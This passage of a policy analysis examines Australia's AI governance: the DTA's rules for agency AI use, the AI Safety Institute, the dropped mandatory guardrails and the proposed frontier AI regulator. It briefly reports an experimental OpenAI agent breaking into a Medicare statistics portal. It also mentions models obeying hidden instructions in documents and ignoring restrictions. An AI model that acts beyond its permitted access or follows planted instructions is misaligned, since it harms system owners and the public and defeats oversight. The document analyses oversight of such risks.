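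Ministers would still have to decide how much inconsistency to accept in return for human judgement. If every aged care assessor could override the tool freely, funding might again depend on who conducted the interview. The government could ask assessors to give written reasons for each override and have senior clinicians check a sample. A high rate of overrides would suggest a problem with the assessor if they came from one person, or with the algorithm if they involved one medical condition.

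## The policy among Australia's other AI safety and governance efforts

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) shares responsibility for AI with several other federal bodies. The table shows how they divided the work as of 4 December 2026. The last row lists a regulator that the government has proposed but not yet created.

| Body | Role in AI | Whom it covers | Do its rules bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
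| DTA | Policy on how agencies use AI | Federal agencies | Yes for non-corporate entities, with exceptions |
| Department of Finance | GovAI, GovAI Chat and chief AI officers | Federal agencies | Non-corporate entities had to appoint a chief AI officer; the tools are optional |
| Department of Industry, Science and Resources | AI policy for the whole economy | Businesses and other organisations | No, its AI guidance is voluntary |
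| Australian AI Safety Institute | Testing advanced models and giving technical advice | Nobody directly | No |
| Department of Home Affairs | Protective security and national security policy on AI | Federal agencies and critical infrastructure | Yes for non-corporate entities, and for infrastructure operators under a separate Act |
| Australian Signals Directorate | Cyber security advice | Agencies and businesses | Mostly no, though Home Affairs makes some of its advice compulsory for agencies |
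| Office of the Australian Information Commissioner | Enforcing privacy law | Most federal agencies and larger businesses | Yes, with civil penalties |
| Australian Competition and Consumer Commission | Enforcing consumer law | Businesses | Yes, with civil penalties |
| Proposed AI safety regulator | Enforcing safety rules for the most advanced models | Frontier AI companies | Yes, if Parliament passes the law |

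Other regulators handle AI in their own fields. The Therapeutic Goods Administration oversees AI in medical device software and the eSafety Commissioner enforces online safety law, as the Australian Government (2026) explained in its reply to a Senate inquiry. The DTA has the most detailed rules on how to use AI, but unlike the privacy and consumer regulators, it cannot take anyone to court.

### The guardrails that never became law

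In September 2024, the month the DTA's policy took effect, the industry department published two documents on AI outside government. The Voluntary AI Safety Standard gave organisations ten "guardrails", or practices for developing and using AI safely. In a separate proposals paper, the department asked whether to make ten very similar guardrails compulsory in high-risk settings.

Both documents included the same nine guardrails, which covered accountability, risk management, data, testing, human control, telling people when AI is involved, ways to challenge its results, sharing information along the supply chain and keeping records. The tenth voluntary guardrail was to consult the people affected, while the tenth compulsory one would have been a conformity assessment, a formal check that the organisation had complied with the rest. The DTA's policy still has no equivalent check.

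The paper offered three ways to make the guardrails binding. Parliament could amend existing laws one by one, pass a framework law that worked through those existing laws, or pass a new Act for the whole economy. A Senate committee favoured the new Act, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024). It also wanted the Act to list general-purpose models, such as large language models, among high-risk uses.

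In October 2025 the National AI Centre, the government body that helps industry adopt AI, released the Guidance for AI Adoption, which condensed the ten voluntary guardrails into six practices. It came with templates that small firms could edit. The government also offered a million free places on a short online course based on the guidance.

On 2 December 2025 the government released its National AI Plan, which relied on existing laws and more guidance for business. Mondaq's *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan. Now What?* describes the mandatory guardrails as officially abandoned. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, wrote that Labor had "dumped" them but also that it was pausing work on them. The government has since planned binding rules of a different kind, so "abandoned" looks more accurate than "on hold".

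The DTA announced version 2.0 of its policy on the same day, so the government made its own agencies assess individual uses of AI just as it gave up on making anyone else do so. This fits the idea that government should meet a higher standard than others, but it makes it harder to argue that the government meant its own rules to lead to rules on industry.

A reasonable argument for relying on existing law is that a new Act could duplicate it. A lender that uses a biased model to refuse loans, for example, may already be breaking anti-discrimination law, however the model works. But existing laws mostly help after the harm has happened, and the person refused a loan has to find out that a model was involved and then show what it did. The guardrails would have required testing and records before any harm occurred.

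The Australian Government (2026) tabled its reply to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, about 16 months after the committee's final report. It repeated that existing laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, including privacy, administrative, consumer, workplace and anti-discrimination law. It said a new technical body, the Australian AI Safety Institute, would help ministers and regulators keep those laws up to date.

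### The AI Safety Institute

In late 2025 the government announced that the AI Safety Institute would open in early 2026. In *Australia To Establish AI Safety Institute*, Lundie (2025) expected it to focus on technical evaluation and information sharing, as its British counterpart does. The institute is part of the industry department, and its general manager, Kate Conroy, sits on the federal AI Review Committee.

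The government gave it A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, an average of A$7.45 million a year, then A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The four-year amount is almost four times the A$7.7 million that the DTA received over four years for AI governance and the review committee, but it is still a small budget for testing advanced AI. If each specialist cost A$250,000 a year with overheads, the annual average would pay for about 30 people and leave nothing for computing.

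The institute's main tasks are to monitor and test frontier AI models (the most capable available), share what it learns with ministers and regulators, and work with an international network of similar institutes, including on joint tests. Australia was a founding member of that network. On 25 May 2026, the institute agreed to share information on model capabilities, evaluation methods and research findings with the UK's AI Security Institute, according to the UK Government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*.

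In its April reply to the Senate, the government said the institute "will not be a regulator". The institute therefore cannot order a company to hand over a model or delay a release, and any access it gets before launch depends on the company's agreement or on a partner abroad.

The institute is supposed to assist federal agencies, among other bodies, but the reply's list of activities does not include testing the AI tools that agencies want to use. A test of a frontier model might measure whether it can find weaknesses in software or help someone make a biological weapon. An agency that sorts hardship claims needs to know whether the model treats claims written in broken English fairly, and a good result on a frontier model test is almost no evidence of that.

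The institute could still save agencies a lot of work. Most agency chat assistants probably run on a few commercial models, and the institute could test these for problems that matter in any office, such as obeying hidden instructions in a document or inventing references. Agencies could attach the results to their own assessments.

### New priorities and a new standard

Ministers began to move away from relying on existing law in July 2026. That month, industry minister Ayres and assistant ministers Leigh and Charlton set out AI safety priorities, five by iTnews's count. They said the priorities would speed up work already under way, and argued that Australians needed confidence in AI's safety before the country could fully benefit from it. The DTA's policy is based on much the same argument about trust.

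One of the five priorities, the framework for automated decisions, applies directly to government. The April reply to the Senate called this a "consistent legislative framework", which suggests that ministers intended an Act, but in July they spoke of a code of practice.

The larger change was a plan for compulsory standards. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised Australian Standards for AI that would build on the government's existing expectations of data centres. The office that is to design the standards and turn them into legislation dates from 15 July, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*. The law firm White & Case concluded in its *Australian AI Update* that the government had decided AI needed purpose-built regulation.

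At this stage most of the specific commitments concerned copyright and data centres, including their use of energy and water. The government put the new office in the prime minister's department, not in the industry department or the DTA. This made sense for standards that involved electricity, artists and national security, but it meant that the DTA, which had two years' experience of writing AI rules, was not leading the work on the next set.

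### Parliament's new committee

Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence on 20 August 2026. *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, 2026) claimed that the idea came from the opposition and welcomed the government's support. According to Clayton Utz's *From patchwork to playbook*, the committee's brief covered the economic, legal, security and social effects of AI, and whether existing laws were adequate.

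The committee wrote to the prime minister on 12 October, well before it finished its report. By then the public had learned that an experimental agent from the US company OpenAI had broken into a Medicare statistics portal in June. UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, which relays a report by ABC News, gives the letter's main proposals:

- experts with access to leading AI companies' systems should carry out independent safety audits;
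- developers of frontier models should track incidents and report them to the government by clear deadlines;
- companies that train frontier models in Australia should give the Australian Signals Directorate early access to new ones;
- the government should monitor the risk that people will use AI to develop biological weapons;
- the government should immediately review the protection of its own data, especially sensitive and national security information.

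Only the last proposal in the list calls for agencies to change anything. It concerns how well they defend their data from other people's AI, not how they use AI themselves.

The committee's Labor chair, Jo Briskey, and its Liberal deputy chair, Jonno Duniam, both signed the letter. But The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports an accusation that the government had vetted the letter, and one senator's worry about interference. The accusation matters because ministers later cited the letter in support of their plans, and their agreement with the committee would count for less if they had helped to shape it. Duniam's signature is some reassurance, since he is in the opposition and had no obvious reason to sign a letter that merely suited the government.

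### The November announcement

On 10 November 2026 the government announced that the new Australian AI Standards would include compulsory safety and security rules for frontier AI companies. The rules would apply to "all frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia", according to the ministers' joint statement, quoted in iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. A new regulator would enforce them, with help from the AI Safety Institute.

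Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, sets out six duties. A company would have to:

1. maintain security controls while it develops and deploys its models;
2. identify and manage serious risks from them;
3. allow independent evaluation;
4. notify the government rapidly of incidents;
5. publish its safety and security frameworks and keep them in place;
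6. respond as the standards change.

The announcement left a precise definition of frontier AI, the start date and the size of the penalties for later. It described frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge of current technological capability", which is hard to apply without a threshold. A threshold based on computing power would be easy to check but would soon be out of date. One based on what a model can do would last longer, but models would need testing before anyone knew whether the rules applied.

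Reports on the timetable differ. UA.News wrote in October that the government had aimed to introduce legislation by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027. Capital Brief reported that the government would introduce it in early 2027. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, from late November, also puts the legislation in 2027. For now, no frontier company has any of these duties under Australian law.

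On the day of the announcement, the government also released the 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the OpenAI incident and accepted them all. The review recommended considering compulsory, time-limited reports on agents that cause cyber incidents and on misaligned behaviour, where a system pursues aims its developer did not intend. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes a possible offence for companies that develop a model which does harm and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent it. The offence's weak point is the word "reasonable", because a court would have to decide what a careful company does. Published safety frameworks would help it decide, so the offence and the frameworks would partly depend on each other.

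### Who would do the evaluations?

Officials told Information Age that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments. This is a much bigger job than the monitoring, testing and advising that the government funded in 2025. If a company disputes a finding that a large penalty depends on, the institute will need evidence that stands up in court.

The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people to do this would come from and how anyone would know they were capable. It wants clear skill requirements for people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. A professional body has an interest in such requirements, but the question is a good one because the institute will compete with the companies it tests for the same few specialists.

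The institute's place in the industry department could also become awkward, because that department works to attract AI investment to Australia. A separate regulator would help, since the institute could report its findings and leave penalties to a body that isn't responsible for attracting investment. But a regulator without its own technical staff would find it hard to disagree with the institute.

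### What the final report added

The joint committee's final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, came out in late November with 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that the committee wants evaluators inside AI laboratories, with "employee-like access" to their systems. Companies that train their models overseas could meet the requirement through the international network of safety institutes. This is practical because Australia is in a weak position, with most frontier training happening elsewhere, and because a company is more likely to cooperate with one evaluation than with a dozen.

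The committee also considered something the November announcement had not addressed, which is that a company may hide a near miss if the regulator can use the company's own report to fine it. It therefore recommended barring regulators from imposing penalties on the basis of certain information that companies must disclose about potential unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise what they found. For the rule to work, investigators would need to keep good records of where they got their evidence, because otherwise a company could claim that every later discovery came from its own report.

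The committee's other recommendations are not limited to frontier companies. It called for a "proportionate, risk-based framework" for developing and deploying AI systems, with penalties, and for a standing parliamentary committee on AI. In early 2025, Parliament's audit committee had also asked for a permanent AI committee.

Piper Alderman mentions the committee's recommendations on government's own use of AI, including those on Commonwealth decision-making and procurement. The committee also called for more money for the AI Safety Institute and for accountability when AI agents perform tasks that people or companies would otherwise do. Such accountability would matter to a government agency that let an AI agent close benefit claims. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* points out that none of the recommendations is law and that the government still has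 to consider them.

### Users and developers

If Parliament passes the frontier rules, the DTA will govern how federal agencies use AI, and the new regulator will govern the companies that develop the most advanced models.

| | DTA's policy | Proposed frontier rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | Federal agencies | Developers of frontier models |
| What gets assessed | One use of AI | A model and the security around it |
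| Who assesses it | The agency itself | The company and independent evaluators |
| What they publish | A transparency statement | A safety and security framework |
| What they report | High-risk uses and a register, to the DTA | Incidents, to the government |
| Penalty | None | "Significant penalties" |
| Status | In force, with most new duties due on 15 December 2026 | Announced, not law |

The division is sensible because a safe model can still be used unsafely. Suppose the hypothetical agency that sorts hardship claims builds its system on a frontier model. The regulator could check whether the developer had secured the model and managed its serious risks, but would have little reason to check whether the agency's system ranks people with poor English last. The agency has to check that itself under the DTA's policy.

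An agency can test its own system thoroughly without learning how the developer's other AI agents behaved in training. Only the developer has those records, and a contract is currently the DTA's best way to get information from a developer.

Neither set of rules covers an ordinary company that uses a non-frontier model. For example, a bank that uses its own small model to refuse loans is not a federal agency or a frontier developer, so only existing law and voluntary guidance apply to it. The guardrails proposed in 2024 were meant for high-risk cases like this one. The frontier rules would not bring those guardrails back, but the joint committee's broader framework might, depending on how the government defines risk.

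Small suppliers to government fall into a similar gap. An agency may buy a specialised tool for reading medical reports from a company that is not a frontier developer. The regulator would not evaluate the tool, so the agency would depend on its own tests and the contract terms it had negotiated.

### Joining the two systems

The DTA's registers could make the frontier rules more useful to agencies. Each register entry lists any product the agency's AI depends on. If a developer reported that one of its models had begun to ignore restrictions, the DTA could search the registers for products built on that model and warn the agencies that use them. The government would have to pass the report to the DTA, and the registers would have to be current, though agencies have to share them only every six months. Agencies would also need to record the model behind each product, because a supplier can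 sell the same model under another name.

The government also needs a clear route for such warnings, because a law that requires companies to notify it quickly will achieve little if agencies are slow to pass the notices on. After OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that pays Medicare benefits, about the Medicare portal, the AI Safety Institute did not hear about it for nine days, according to Information Age.

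Agencies also face three separate stocktakes between December 2026 and April 2027:

- **Decisions.** The Privacy Act's new disclosure duty on automated decisions starts on 10 December. The Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) advises organisations to build an inventory that includes spreadsheets with formulas.
- **AI uses.** By 15 December, agencies under the DTA's policy must have a register of in-scope AI use cases, though they can leave checking their existing ones until 30 April.
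- **Weak systems.** By March, agencies must complete a stocktake for Home Affairs of systems with faulty settings that AI agents could exploit.

The three lists will overlap, but none can replace the others. A spreadsheet that calculates payments but contains no AI belongs only in the privacy inventory. A chat assistant that summarises classified papers could be in the DTA's register without affecting any decision about a person. An old website that publishes statistics may belong only on Home Affairs' list. To compile any of the lists, an agency must first find out what it runs, and a well-organised agency would do that once. The DTA and Home Affairs could help by agreeing on a common set of fields.

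### Has the DTA's policy been a model for others?

The government said in 2024 that the public expected it to set an example in its use of AI. In 2026 it told the Senate that it was using the public service "to lead in AI capability and responsible adoption". If the DTA's rules had served as a model, other organisations should have copied them, or at least cited them in their own.

Some evidence supports the claim. The DTA has reported that 21 agencies published transparency statements without having to. The national guidance for business also asks for much the same things as the DTA's policy:

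| Guidance for AI Adoption | Nearest part of the DTA's policy |
|---|---|
| Decide who is accountable | Accountable officials and use case owners |
| Understand impacts and plan accordingly | Impact assessment |
| Measure and manage risks | Inherent and residual risk ratings |
| Share essential information | Transparency statements |
| Test and monitor | Owners' duty to monitor, and the optional technical standard |
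| Maintain human control | Questions in the assessment form on oversight and switching a system off |

But the match is only weak evidence of who influenced whom. The guidance grew out of the voluntary standard, which appeared in the same month that the DTA's first policy took effect, so neither could have been based much on the other's results. Both drew on the AI Ethics Principles of 2019. Version 2.0 of the DTA's policy, with its owners and impact assessments, came out two months after the guidance for business, so any borrowing at that point may have gone from industry guidance to government.

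New South Wales had a compulsory framework for assessing its agencies' AI in 2022, two years before the DTA's policy, and its current rules on review are stricter. Corporate entities within the federal government can follow the DTA's policy voluntarily, but they have been slow to appoint chief AI officers, which suggests that many do not rush to adopt non-binding rules.

Ministers linked the frontier rules to the OpenAI incident and to the committee's letter. The DTA's policy lacks two of the rules' main features, independent evaluation and penalties. The rules' duty to publish a safety framework resembles the policy's duty to publish a transparency statement, but safety frameworks were already common among the large AI companies.

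To show the Senate how the public service was leading on AI, the government described GovAI, GovAI Chat and the plan to spread AI across the service. That passage does not mention the DTA's policy, which would have been the obvious example of responsible use.

The government was not in a strong position to set an example when it started, because many agencies were already using AI without a policy for it. iTnews' *Gov needs to run an AI use census* reported that Parliament's audit committee still wanted legislation on how the public sector could use AI in early 2025, after the DTA's first policy had taken effect. The committee's view that the policy was not enough makes it hard to recommend as a model to businesses such as banks.

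It may also be too early for other organisations to copy the policy's more useful parts, such as the register and the risk rating. Few would adopt these before knowing whether they work, and most agencies have until 15 December to put theirs in place. A company can read the DTA's assessment form now, but it cannot yet see a large number of completed assessments or learn which questions helped agencies identify a bad system. The DTA could help by publishing a sample of real assessments in 2027, with the sensitive parts removed and a note on what each agency changed as a result.

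The government is more likely to influence companies through its purchasing than by setting an example. A supplier that keeps logs and explains its model's training data to win a federal contract may find it simplest to do the same for all its customers. This influence depends on agencies keeping the demanding clauses in their contracts, and it is strongest with suppliers that need the government's business.
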